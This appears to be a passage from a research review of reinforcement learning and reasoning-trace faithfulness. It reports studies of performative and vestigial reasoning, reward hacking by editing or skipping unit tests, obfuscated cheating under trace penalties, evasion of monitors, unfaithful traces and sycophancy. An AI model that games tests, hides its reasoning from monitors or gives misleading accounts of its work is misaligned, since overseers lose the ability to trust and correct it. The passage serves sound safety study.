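The researchers classified 58.0% of the mismatches as "confabulated steps", in which the answer's probability barely moves. They interpret these as text written after the model has settled on an answer. But the formal definition requires only a mismatch and a change in probability of less than 0.02, not a high probability. A step would also count if the text had already given the answer and the lens had failed to detect it. A closer look at 314 traces is more reassuring, since the probability stayed above 0.3 throughout these steps and averaged 0.85.

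Li and colleagues used the same 314 traces to answer the objection that the model might be checking its work. The committed answer never changed during a confabulated step, and they argue that real checking would sometimes have led to a revision. This argument is nearly circular, because a check that found a mistake would have changed the probability, and the step then wouldn't have counted as confabulated.

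Their interventions are better evidence. They took traces in which no other kind of mismatch stood out and replaced one confabulated step with text of the same length from another trace. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, well within the noise, compared with 2.0 points when they replaced a nearby step. So the confabulated steps mattered less, although no single step mattered much on average. But on PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, replacing a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

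Cutting the trace also gave mixed results. On a logical deduction task, the model's accuracy was 8.0 points higher when the researchers cut its trace at a confabulated step than when they cut it one or two steps away. On the harder MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond problems, the location of the cut made no difference. The label "performative" therefore seems to fit late steps on simpler tasks much better than late steps on harder ones.

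Text written after an answer can change it. When Li and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to verify each step, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on logical deduction rose from 27.5% to 77.5%, while Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on PrOntoQA fell from 87.5% to 65.0%. Each test had only 40 questions, and part of Qwen's gain may come from a second chance to write the answer in a readable form. Still, a developer who cut every trace at the first sign that the model had committed to an answer would lose some useful checks along with the filler.

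### Removing the evidence that a trace cites

Some traces cite the evidence they are based on, and a tester can remove that evidence to see whether the answer changes. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, did this with small models that answer questions about videos. Each step of the trace cites a time span and a box within the picture. The researchers ran the model once to see which boxes it cited, again with those boxes blacked out, and a third time with boxes of the same size blacked out elsewhere on the same frames. The cite gap is the share of correct answers that become wrong in the second run minus the share that become wrong in the third.

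The benchmarks were CLEVRER, which has simulated scenes of colliding objects, and NExT-QA, which has real videos. The table shows the results for one model, with the same weights throughout. The last row comes from a follow-up test that blacked out, in every frame, everything named in the trace.

| What the researchers blacked out | Answers that became wrong | With same-size boxes elsewhere | Gap |
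|---|---|---|---|
| Cited boxes, CLEVRER | 16.5% | 7.7% | 0.089 |
| Cited boxes, NExT-QA | 2.8% | 2.5% | 0.003 |
| Everything the trace named, NExT-QA | 11.0% | 6.2% | 0.048 |

The usual way to assess such citations is to check whether the box contains what the step mentions. The model's boxes passed on both benchmarks. On CLEVRER, 78% overlapped well with the named object. On NExT-QA, about 60% matched the output of an object detector, compared with less than 20% for randomly placed boxes. The NExT-QA test was fairly lenient, since the training boxes came from the same detector, and a manual check found the box on the right thing in only 52% of steps. But the gap stayed close to zero even for traces where every box matched the detector.

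The last row suggests why. A NExT-QA citation usually covers two of the 16 frames the model sees, but the person or object it names is visible in about 14. If the cited box is removed, the model can often find the same person or object in another frame. A small cite gap therefore doesn't prove that the model ignored the box, just as an unchanged answer after one step is deleted doesn't prove that the model ignored that step.

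A large gap also needs careful interpretation. Black boxes are unusual inputs that can disrupt an answer wherever they appear, so the comparison with same-size boxes elsewhere is essential. The model writes a new trace in each run, so the test measures whether the answer depends on part of the video, not on the words of the trace. Models trained to answer CLEVRER questions without a trace relied on the relevant objects about as much as models that wrote one.

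These results are a reason for caution about rewarding accurate citations. On NExT-QA, such a reward would go to boxes that are often in the right place but make almost no difference to the answer. When Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy added rewards for well-placed boxes, neither accuracy nor citation quality changed by more than the normal variation between training runs.

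## Does rewarding only the answer keep the reasoning honest?

Under an outcome reward, a trace affects the reward only if it changes the answer, so the model has no reason to write for a scorer. But the reward doesn't require the trace to have any connection to how the model reached its answer, which is why all three models that multiplied 17 by 6 received full marks. Yu and colleagues, who devised the causal importance and sufficiency scores, describe a common assumption that traces trained this way do reliably show how the model reached its answer.

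### How idle text survives

Because all the tokens in a response share one advantage, an update can reinforce useless text by accident. In the earlier group of eight responses, the two correct ones have an advantage of +1.73 each and the six wrong ones −0.58 each. Suppose four of the eight contain the sentence "Let me look at this from another angle," which has no effect on the answer. If both correct responses are among those four, the advantages of the four add up to +2.31 and the update makes the sentence more likely. If neither is, the total is −2.31 and the update makes the sentence less likely. If only one is, the total is zero.

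Over many updates these accidents roughly cancel out, while training steadily reinforces text that helps the model. Training therefore favours useful reasoning on average, but nothing in it removes useless reasoning, so a sentence that was common before training, or became common by luck, can stay.

Text can also start out useful and then lose its function, which some researchers call vestigial reasoning, by analogy with vestigial organs. Their main example is a model that approves or denies loan applications under a hidden rule, such as approving Canadians and denying Americans. Early in training, mentioning the applicant's nationality in the trace makes the rewarded decision more likely, so training reinforces the mention. The same updates also teach the model to go straight from the application to the decision. Once it can do that, mentioning nationality no longer improves the decision,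 but training doesn't penalize it either, so the mention can remain.

If this is right, the trained model should make much the same decisions without writing a trace. When experimenters made it answer immediately, most of its decisions stayed the same. Accuracy fell slightly, perhaps only because the model had never seen that instruction in training. This was an informal test on one very easy task, so it shows that vestigial reasoning can happen but not how common it is.

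The loan experiments also suggest that an outcome reward can make traces less informative. Training made the model mention the deciding attribute more often under some hidden rules and less often under others. One explanation is that the model starts with ordinary ideas about lending, so a trace that discusses income usually leads to the right decision when the rule is to approve people with a positive net income, but to the wrong one when the rule is to approve people with a *negative* net income. Under the second rule, traces about other things lead to the right decision more often, so the model learns to decide by income without writing about it, even though nobody penalised it for mentioning income.

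### Would length penalties or harder tasks remove it?

A length penalty would probably remove a lot of idle text. But it is a process reward, so adding one gives up the simplicity of rewarding only the answer. On a task as easy as the loan decisions, the model would probably write no reasoning at all, and readers would lose even an unreliable record of what it considered.

Some people worry that, on harder tasks, pressure to save words would produce a shorthand that humans can't read. Others favour short traces because a long one has more room for a hidden code. Both views are guesses about what training would do.

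The other objection is that vestigial reasoning can occur only on easy tasks, because a model can't skip its trace if it has no other way to get the answer. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove a formal version of this in *Ceiling of a Task*. A model processes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of sequential steps before it writes a token. Each token then becomes part of the input, which allows more steps. On some tasks, the number of steps needed grows with the length of the problem, so no model, however it was trained, can keep its full accuracy on long problems without the content of its trace.

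One such task is to follow five objects through a long series of rearrangements. Small models that wrote down the running result solved the task at every length tested, up to 128 rearrangements. When the researchers erased the trace before the models answered, accuracy fell to chance. The same happened to models that had gone through reinforcement learning.

On the mathematics benchmarks MATH-500 and AIME, erasing the trace lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points. The theorem gives no exact prediction for these benchmarks because nobody knows how well a model could do on them without a trace, but the drop is far too large for the traces to be irrelevant to the answers. Models trained with GRPO showed the same pattern even when the reward was random, which suggests that the dependence came mostly from the difficulty of the problems and not from rewarding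 correct answers.

These results don't show that every part of a trace matters. Shuffling the sentences did no harm, and when the researchers kept only the beginning of a trace, accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer. A model may have to use its trace to solve a hard problem, but the trace can still contain a lot of filler. The theorem also allows the necessary text to be unreadable or misleading.

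A hard task doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to reason. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies a very simple model that must follow a path through a graph, which it can't do without a trace. Rewarding only the final answer was enough to teach the model to move from point to point, and moving this way also worked on longer paths. But this required enough easy examples with short paths, and learning became infeasible as their share approached zero.

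*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case. Its problems give the price of one dish and a series of comparisons between dishes, then ask for the price of another dish five to fourteen steps away. In half the problems, the researchers removed a comparison that the solution needs, so the right answer is "Unknown". They trained three small models using GRPO with an outcome reward. All three ended up answering "Unknown" every time, so they got only the unanswerable problems right and scored exactly 50%.

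Before training, the models could almost never solve the answerable problems, so there was very little correct reasoning to reinforce, while a one-word answer was right half the time. Training on easier problems first raised two of the models to 94.1% and 97.1%, but the smallest stayed at 50%. Adding a correct worked solution to every GRPO group helped all three, which reached between 60.6% and 99.3%. The collapse wasn't universal, since one of the models reached 78.3% with ordinary GRPO on a set of logic problems. But it shows that models can learn a shortcut from the reward even when the task requires reasoning.

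### Forty tasks before and after training

Yu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of how an outcome reward affects traces. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, separately on each of 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks, with 20,000 examples per task. They chose tasks the model could already solve sometimes, and measured its traces before and after training.

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks, meaning the model gave nearly the same answer however early the researchers cut its trace. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the other tasks.

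The traces on low-scoring tasks tend to be plans that the model never carries out. On a small version of sudoku, the trained model wrote "I will deduce the missing numbers" and described the rules, then gave its answer without filling in a single square. On a task that involves rotating, mirroring and cropping a grid of numbers, it listed the operations but not the results. Accuracy on such tasks could improve anyway.

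The result was even starker for Llama 3.2-3B, a model from a different family. Its prompt showed the required layout with the placeholder "reasoning process here" between the tags. By the end of training on futoshiki, another number puzzle, the model's whole trace was that placeholder. A format reward that checks for a non-empty trace would have accepted it.

To test whether the traces had any effect that the truncation test missed, the researchers trained new copies of the model to answer directly, with no trace and otherwise the same settings. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the copies without traces did better by about 5 percentage points on average. On the remaining tasks, the models with traces did better by 18 points. This comparison is better evidence than erasing a finished trace, because the new copies could adapt during training to working without one.

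A follow-up experiment on eight of the low-scoring tasks suggests that they can benefit from written reasoning. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers had the model imitate worked traces from a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, leaving out the final answers. They then trained it with the outcome reward as before. The figures below are approximate.

| Worked traces imitated first | Causal importance at the end | Sufficiency at the end |
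|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Without the worked traces, accuracy levelled off at around 30%. With the larger sets it reached roughly 50% to 63%. So written reasoning could have helped a good deal on these tasks, and the outcome reward alone didn't lead the model to it. Once the model had a useful way of reasoning, the same reward strengthened it. (Adding the two measures to the reward also raised them, without the worked traces.)

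Across the 40 tasks, those with higher causal importance before training tended to have higher causal importance afterwards, with a correlation of 0.40. For sufficiency, the correlation was 0.62. An outcome reward seems to build on whatever reasoning is already there.

How far these results apply to larger models is uncertain. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 ended with low scores on most tasks. The 7-billion-parameter version ended with higher sufficiency on more of them, though its causal importance was still close to zero on some. All of these models are small, had no earlier training in long reasoning, and could write at most 1,024 tokens before answering.

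The results were more encouraging on harder mathematics. On the hardest level of the MATH dataset, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. This fits the point about harder tasks. But a trace can matter to the answer and still be wrong. In the researchers' example from the end of this training, the model has to find the area enclosed by two V-shaped lines. The region is a square, but the model treats it as a triangle, puts two of the corners outside the region, and still gets the correct area of 4.5.

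### When the trace and the answer disagree

The gap between reasoning and answer is easier to see in models that answer questions about images. For *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about counting and spatial relations. They rewarded the outcome, with a small bonus for format: a correct, properly formatted answer earned 1, and a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1. At intervals during training, another language model judged whether the conclusion of each trace matched the answer that followed it.

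Accuracy rose during training, but the traces generally became less consistent with the answers. The researchers call this a loss of faithfulness, a term they explicitly use to mean agreement between trace and answer, not whether the model used the trace. They plot the decline but don't state its size, and the results varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed. The direction of the trend is therefore more believable than any estimate of its size.

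A trace that agrees with its answer may still be performative, as the multiplication examples showed. But if a trace concludes one thing and the model answers another, the answer can't have come from that conclusion. In one test, the researchers began the trace themselves with a false statement that some yellow apples were at the top of a picture. SpaceR, an existing model trained with reinforcement learning, continued the trace from there, concluded that the apples were at the top, and then correctly answered "bottom right".

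That example used a deliberately misleading start, so the model did well to ignore its trace. But the models that best resisted such starts were also the least consistent, even on ordinary questions. A developer who looked only at accuracy would consider such a model robust, even though its traces would often mislead readers about why it answered as it did.

Zhao and colleagues also replaced the traces of five existing models with a fixed one containing little more than "Okay let's see." In 25 comparisons across five benchmarks, accuracy rose in 12, fell in 12 and stayed the same in one, and the largest fall was 2.25 percentage points. The models' confidence in their answers fell, so the traces had some effect, but most of the accuracy on these visual tasks didn't depend on the traces' content. Commercial models from OpenAI and Google had more consistent traces, though the reason is hard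 to know because their training isn't public.

### Right answers by shortcut

A trace can agree with its answer and still avoid the reasoning the problem was meant to test. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for this in 3,528 solutions by eleven models to difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. They counted a correct solution as a shortcut if it replaced an essential step with a guess, a search or a remembered result. One model, asked to derive the shape of a hanging elastic rope, got stuck, wrote "Given time constraints, let's recall known fact", and gave the shape from memory with a two-line justification.

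Of the answers that earned credit, the share reached by shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for the much weaker GPT-4.1. Across all solutions, right or wrong, shortcuts appeared in 2.2% of those for textbook problems, 28.3% for competition problems and 37.4% for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. Harder tasks therefore don't reliably make models reason soundly, and they also create more occasions when guessing is the best a model can do.

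A panel of language models made these judgements and agreed with human experts on about 75% of a test sample. It missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts had identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions, so the researchers treat their figures as lower bounds. That is reasonable for the overall rate, but false alarms could outnumber misses for a model that seldom takes shortcuts.

The definition is also open to argument. In the paper's main example, a model has to find six consecutive primes with a given product. It takes the sixth root of the product to estimate their size, tests nearby numbers, and multiplies until it finds a match. The researchers call this a shortcut because it bypasses the intended number theory. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so the multiplication proves the answer, and many mathematicians would accept it.

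Stronger evidence comes from telling models not to take shortcuts and letting them decline to answer. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost accuracy had come from answers the models couldn't derive, or at least didn't derive when told to.

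Ren and colleagues suggest that models take shortcuts because RLVR gives full reward for a guess that turns out right and nothing for giving up. They present this as a conjecture and didn't train any models to test it. The incentive is real, as the "Unknown" answers in the dish-price problems showed. But shortcuts became less common across successive versions of GPT and Gemini, and in Claude Opus they declined over three versions before rising again in the fourth, so changes in training between versions didn't always produce more shortcuts. The audit also covered the solutions that models wrote for the reader, which may leave out a derivation that the model did in a hidden trace.

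Checking each step for mistakes is not a good way to catch shortcuts, because a shortcut such as a numerical search can be free of errors. When the researchers ran a step checker on correct answers, it found nothing wrong with 14.7% of the shortcut solutions and flagged 53.0% of the clean ones for small slips. A process reward based on correct steps would therefore penalise many honest solutions and let some shortcuts through.

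### Rewarding the steps instead

Even so, rewarding steps might produce better traces than rewarding answers. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, compared the two on GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, using a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. They avoided a learned scorer. A program compared each calculation in the trace with those in a worked solution, and the process reward was

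R_process = matching steps / total steps

with a penalty for traces more than one and a half times as long as the worked solution. Other runs used the usual outcome reward or a weighted mix of the two.

The accuracy figures in the table come from all 1,319 test questions, and the other columns come from a sample of 45. A valid trace has no contradictions or unsupported jumps. The last column is the average difference in number of steps between the trace and the worked solution.

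| Reward | Accuracy | Valid traces | Matching steps | Difference in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 33.13% | 0.56 | 0.79 | 3.00 |
| Outcome only | 53.75% | 0.40 | 0.77 | 3.64 |
| Process only | 63.73% | 0.22 | 0.64 | 6.49 |
| 0.9 process, 0.1 outcome | 61.10% | 0.60 | 0.84 | 3.49 |

The process reward gave the best accuracy but the worst traces. In the paper's table, process-only training produced traces with fewer valid steps, and lengths further from the worked solutions, than either the outcome reward or no training at all. This contradicts the abstract, which says that process-only training improved both measures. The researchers' description of the traces agrees with the table. They found the process-only traces wordy and sometimes repetitive, and GPT-4o, acting as a judge, often found contradictions in them.

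The accuracy gain is easier to understand, because partial credit for steps separates better attempts from worse ones even when a small model gets every answer in a group wrong. "Process only" is also a slightly misleading name here. The last calculation in a worked solution usually produces the answer, so a model that matches every step will nearly always be right.

Repetition may explain some of the damage to the traces. If two of three steps match, the reward is 0.67. If the model repeats a matching step three more times and each copy counts, the reward rises to 0.83. But the length penalty should have limited this, and, strangely, the model trained to match steps had the lowest share of matching steps. Either the reward and the later measurement counted steps differently, or the sample of 45 was unrepresentative.

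That sample is small enough to weaken the comparison. A validity of 0.22 is 10 traces out of 45, and 0.40 is 18, a gap that could plausibly be due to chance. The gap between process-only training (10 traces) and the 0.9/0.1 mix (27 traces) is too wide for that. But the researchers trained only once with each reward, so neither comparison accounts for differences between training runs. Accuracy also did not rise or fall steadily as the mix changed. An equal mix reached 57.40%, but a mix with 0.1 process and 0.9 outcome reached only 49.30%, below the outcome reward alone. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two signals conflicted, though ordinary variation between runs could also be the reason. They describe even the ten-point accuracy gap as indicative, not confirmed.

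The older comparison by Uesato and colleagues found nearly the opposite, though their model was 140 times the size and learned by imitating solutions rather than from a reward for matched steps. Together, the two studies give little support to a general rule that rewarding steps makes traces sounder or that rewarding answers makes them worse. Neither study cut or altered the traces to see whether the answers changed, so a trace counted as valid could still have been performative.

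## What happens when training penalises what the reasoning says?

Format, step and rubric rewards mostly reward a model for writing something the developer wants to see. A developer can also lower the reward when the trace contains something unwelcome, such as a plan to cheat. This is appealing because reasoning models often state such plans openly. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI ran the best-known experiment on this, reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). The penalty reduced cheating somewhat, but a monitor reading the traces could no longer detect most of the cheating that remained.

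### Catching cheats by reading the trace

The first half of the study involved no penalty. OpenAI was training what was then its most advanced reasoning model on coding tasks that required changing a program so that it passed all its unit tests, which are short programs that each check one piece of a larger one. During training, the model found two exploits that worked in almost every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip tests.

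Baker and colleagues used a weaker model, GPT-4o, as a monitor. One version read the whole attempt, including the trace, and the other read only the model's actions and outputs. Both exploits left recognisable strings in the code, so the researchers could search for them afterwards and calculate each monitor's recall, the share of actual cheats it flagged.

| What the monitor read | Recall, early exit | Recall, skipped tests | Overall recall | Precision |
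|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Trace, actions and outputs | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Precision here is the share of flagged attempts that used one of the two known exploits. The monitors' task was to flag any kind of cheating, so the share of flags that were correct is probably higher. A smaller monitor, GPT-4o-mini, had a recall of only 12% even with the trace, partly because it often failed to give a verdict.

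The trace helped so much because the model was frank in it. Some traces contain the words "Let's hack".

### Adding the penalty

For the second half of the study, the researchers trained a less advanced model and deliberately made cheating easy. The model could edit the tests and the testing software, although its prompt told it not to. An attempt counted as cheating if it passed every test but failed at least one after the researchers undid the model's changes to the tests. This measure misses other kinds of cheating, such as writing the expected outputs into the program. The monitor, again GPT-4o, read only the trace, so the researchers could isolate the effect on the trace.

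With an outcome reward alone, the model learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems, and it wrote in its traces that it was doing so. By halfway through training, the monitor's recall was almost perfect. In a separate run, an attempt had to pass the tests and also avoid a flag from the monitor. The penalised model cheated less than the unpenalised one and wrote more genuine solutions. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor's recall fell to nearly zero. (The paper plots the cheating rates without stating them as numbers.)

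Low recall on its own would be weak evidence of concealment. Suppose a model cheats in 100 attempts and the monitor flags 95 of them. If training only eliminated those 95, the monitor would miss all five remaining cheats and its recall would be zero, even though the model hadn't learned any new way to escape notice. But eliminating flagged cheats can't explain why unflagged cheating was common with the penalty, when it had been rare without it because the monitor caught almost all of the unpenalised model's cheats. A change in the trace hid the cheating from a reader while the cheating continued, which is obfuscation.

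Baker and colleagues compared the penalty with using the same monitor to filter solutions from the unpenalised model. They sampled up to 32 solutions from that model, stopping when one passed the monitor. Early in training, the penalised model solved more problems than the filtered one and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through training, cheating rose quickly among the penalised model's accepted solutions but stayed low among the filtered model's.

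Filtering also had a drawback, because by midway through training the unpenalised model often couldn't produce a single acceptable solution in 32 tries. Someone who needed working code wouldn't get it, but they would at least know they didn't have it.

### Why silence can pay best

Suppose that cheating always passes the tests, an honest attempt passes 30% of the time, and passing earns a reward of 1. Suppose also that the monitor correctly ignores a trace that mentions a cheat only to reject it. To make the incentive clearer, the table gives the average reward under four arrangements.

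| What the model does | Tests only | Flagged traces earn 0 | Monitor also catches 90% of silent cheats | Cheat no longer passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats and reveals it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheats silently | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Considers cheating, works honestly | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Works honestly, never mentions cheating | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Penalising the trace changes one entry, the reward for cheating openly. Silent cheating still earns more than three times as much as honest work. (A careless monitor would also flag the third row, which would teach the model not to write about cheats that it rejects.)

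This may also explain why the penalty seemed to work so well at first. If the model rarely cheats without saying so in its reasoning, then once open cheating is no longer rewarded, training mostly reinforces honest attempts. When silent cheating becomes common enough, it gets more reward and training reinforces it instead.

Let q be the chance that honest work passes, d the chance that the monitor catches a silent cheat from the act itself, and P the penalty for being caught. A silent cheat then earns 1 − dP on average, and honest work pays better when

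dP > 1 − q

With q = 0.3 and P = 1, the monitor has to catch more than 70% of silent cheats for honest work to earn more reward on average. A monitor with 60% recall, which GPT-4o achieved from actions alone, would leave silent cheating with an expected reward of 0.4, compared with 0.3 for honest work. Doubling the penalty lowers the threshold to 35%. Easier problems also lower it, to 20% if honest work passes 80% of the time and P = 1. But the detection rate d can fall during training, because the policy may learn to avoid whatever the monitor detects.

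The remedy in the last column is the cleanest because a model gains nothing by hiding a cheat that doesn't work. In the run with the advanced model, OpenAI patched the bugs behind the two exploits, and their use dropped sharply. But developers can only patch what they find. Baker and colleagues point out that patching only the cheats a trace monitor finds could favour cheats that the traces don't reveal, though they had seen no evidence of this.

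### Penalising the act instead

Several experiments have since penalised cheating itself. In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems with a loophole that let it replace the function that graded its work. Without intervention, the model ended up exploiting the loophole in about 79% of its answers. The rate was about 0% when a perfect monitor with access to the real tests penalised exploits by as much reward as a correct answer earned. The penalised model also solved more problems than one trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers.

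Real monitors make mistakes. When the researchers made the monitor wrong 10% of the time, the model cheated in 15% of its answers on average, and one of three runs learned the exploit. Less accurate monitors also hurt the model's programming, probably because they penalised innocent code. With a probe on the model's activations, the model didn't cheat at all, even though the probe was right only 80% of the time during training. So the kind of mistake a monitor makes seems to matter more than how many it makes. The model ran with its reasoning mode off, so these results can't show what the penalty would do to a reasoning trace.

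The size of the penalty matters for a reason specific to GRPO. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on programming problems with a prompt that permitted shortcuts. A monitor used the model's activations during code writing to give each attempt a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The reward was 1 for passing the visible tests, minus λ times the suspicion score.

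Suppose a group contains seven honest failures and one cheat with a monitor score of 0.9. If λ = 1, the honest failures earn 0 and the cheat earns 0.1. After normalisation, the cheat has an advantage of +2.65, the same as it would have without the monitor. If λ = 2, the cheat earns −0.8 and its advantage is −2.65. Because normalisation rescales the rewards within each group, a penalty that looks severe can have no effect on hard problems, just as a tiny format bonus can have a large effect.

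Jiang and colleagues found roughly this pattern. The table gives results on problems not used in training, from runs all trained on the same mix of problems. The first column of figures is the share of passing solutions that involved cheating.

| Penalty weight λ | Cheating among passing solutions | Honest passes per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
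| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

The strong penalty more than tripled the number of honest passes, so it did more than stop the model from passing. (Not all of these honest solutions were fully correct. Those that also passed a set of hidden tests made up 5.8% of attempts without a penalty and 15.6% with the strong one.)

But penalising the cheating itself doesn't help if the monitor relies on superficial evidence of it. The same researchers tried a penalty from a simple detector based on the words in the finished code. At first, the detector scored a cheat higher than an honest solution 96% of the time. By step 240 it did so only 14% of the time, much worse than guessing, and almost half of the passing solutions in training were cheats again. The activation monitor, which had played no part in that run, still flagged 96% of those cheats.

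*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that models can evade even very accurate monitors by exploiting systematic flaws in them. It also describes better-designed monitors that cut reward hacking from 70–100% to zero in two settings, medical chat and biography writing. Adding easier problems to the coding tasks could also reduce cheating, as we would expect from the inequality above.

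A low score from the monitor used in training is poor evidence that the training has worked. In Zhou and Tao (2026), *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, the median score was zero both in runs where the model ended up cheating in 9% of attempts and in runs where it cheated in 94%.

### Concealment or leftover habit?

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a summary of Baker and colleagues' work, compares two traces. In a few lines, the unpenalised model says that it will skip all the tests, and then does. The penalised model considers several possible causes of a bug in a much longer trace, then makes a failing test pass without fixing anything.

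Biddulph (2025), in *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, suggests that most of the long trace is left over from earlier in training. Biddulph had previously read it as a show put on for the monitor. On the newer account, the model starts out writing long, sincere attempts and sometimes cheats when it gets stuck. Without a penalty, it gradually learns to skip the attempt and go straight to the cheat. With the penalty, it seldom writes openly about cheating, so it never learns to start with the cheat. The long attempt stays as vestigial reasoning, like the mentions of nationality in the loan experiments. Biddulph labels this account speculation.

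Cutting or deleting the trace wouldn't be enough to show why a model wrote it. In an informal experiment by another researcher, a model trained to file expense claims received more reward for larger claims and lost reward for openly planning to lie. It learned to overclaim while writing innocent-looking traces, and it kept overclaiming when the researcher deleted them. This makes it unlikely that the traces contained a coded plan, but the result would be the same if they were a leftover habit or a useless display.

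Biddulph suggests looking at the history of training, which would be more informative. If the long attempts are a habit, they should already be common before the model starts to cheat, and the penalty should only preserve them. If the penalty produced them, they should become longer or more elaborate once it starts to affect training, and the more elaborate ones should be flagged less often. The two published traces come from the end of training and fit both accounts.

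For someone relying on the monitor, the distinction matters less than it seems, because under both accounts the trace looks like honest work even though the model has tampered with the tests. Neither account requires the model to intend to deceive anyone.

### Empty text and misleading text

Obfuscation has the same cause as the gaming of format, step and rubric rewards. The reward depends on the text, which the model can change without changing the work behind it. When training rewards a model for including something, the easiest response is often filler, such as the single sentence that earned full marks from a step scorer in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment. If training instead penalises what the text says, the model can leave out the one sentence a supervisor most needs and keep everything else.

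Filler is usually easier to catch than obfuscated reasoning. Any reader can see that "Thank you." doesn't solve a mathematics problem, and accuracy on the task collapses too. An obfuscated trace reads well and the tests still pass, so researchers can discover the problem only by measuring the behaviour separately. Baker and colleagues could do this because they had built the loophole themselves.

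The division isn't perfect, because a rubric can reward a misleading claim, such as a false claim to have checked the units, and a penalty can produce filler. *Learned chain of thought obfuscation generalises to unseen tasks* describes a replication with two small Qwen models, which earned reward for using leaked hints on multiple-choice questions and lost some of that reward if their traces revealed they had done so. Some of the resulting traces had almost no content, and others looked like normal reasoning. The models used the hints almost every time, and the monitor flagged almost none of the traces.

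A penalty can also make a trace less useful to a monitor without reducing the trace's influence on the answer. Baker and colleagues argue that a trace can be perfectly useful to a monitor without influencing the answer at all. A decision to cheat, made in the model's internal computation, might produce both the cheat and a sentence announcing it. Biddulph guesses that the unpenalised model's short, frank traces were of this kind. If so, they were both performative and highly monitorable. A test that cuts traces short might give the penalised and unpenalised models similar scores, while the monitor's recall differed by almost 100 percentage points.

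### How much weight can the experiment bear?

There is a reasonable case for the penalty, because it reduced cheating and produced more genuine solutions. A developer with a reliable measure of cheating could stop training before obfuscation set in and keep those gains. But a developer who could run that measure on every attempt would do better to penalise cheating directly. Stopping early makes most sense when the measure is too expensive for that, for example when people have to inspect a sample of solutions by hand.

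The setting also favoured obfuscation, because a model can edit a test without a written plan and the monitor couldn't see the edit. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor that saw the model's actions would catch cheats this crude. More complicated cheats may be hard to carry out without reasoning about them in the trace, so penalising that reasoning might also prevent the cheating. Baker and colleagues expect this protection to weaken as models become able to do more without writing it down. The replication also used a simple cheat, since picking a leaked answer takes no reasoning. Its graphs show the clearest examples from four runs, so they illustrate the effect but are less useful for measuring its typical size.

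Obfuscation can spread beyond the tasks where training rewarded it. In the replication, the penalised models also used hints without mentioning them on a type of question they had not seen in training, and agreed with users' dangerous medical beliefs without revealing why. The effect was weaker and appeared in only some of the tests when the hints were in ordinary prose instead of marked sections.

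OpenAI advises developers of frontier reasoning models not to put strong pressure on traces. A developer who doesn't want users to see unsuitable reasoning can instead show them a summary written by a separate model. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori et al., 2025) found that penalising only the final output can also affect the trace. The paper gives two reasons. First, a model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking traces too. Second, the output depends on the text before it, so a safe-looking trace makes a safe-looking output more likely, and rewarding the output reinforces the trace as well.

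The advice is also harder to follow than it sounds, because developers can put pressure on traces without meaning to. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have accidentally let graders see traces during training, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

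## What did accidental grading of reasoning do to released models?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that graders had read some of their models' traces during training, although both companies try to prevent this. OpenAI looked for damage and detected none, while the evidence on Anthropic's models is more mixed. Neither company has shown that the grading did no damage, which would be much harder than showing that it happened.

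### How a grader comes to see a trace

Developers train a model in many environments. Each environment is software that sets a task, records the model's attempt (an episode) and sends part of that record to a grader. If the code that prepares the record doesn't remove the reasoning trace, the grader receives it too.

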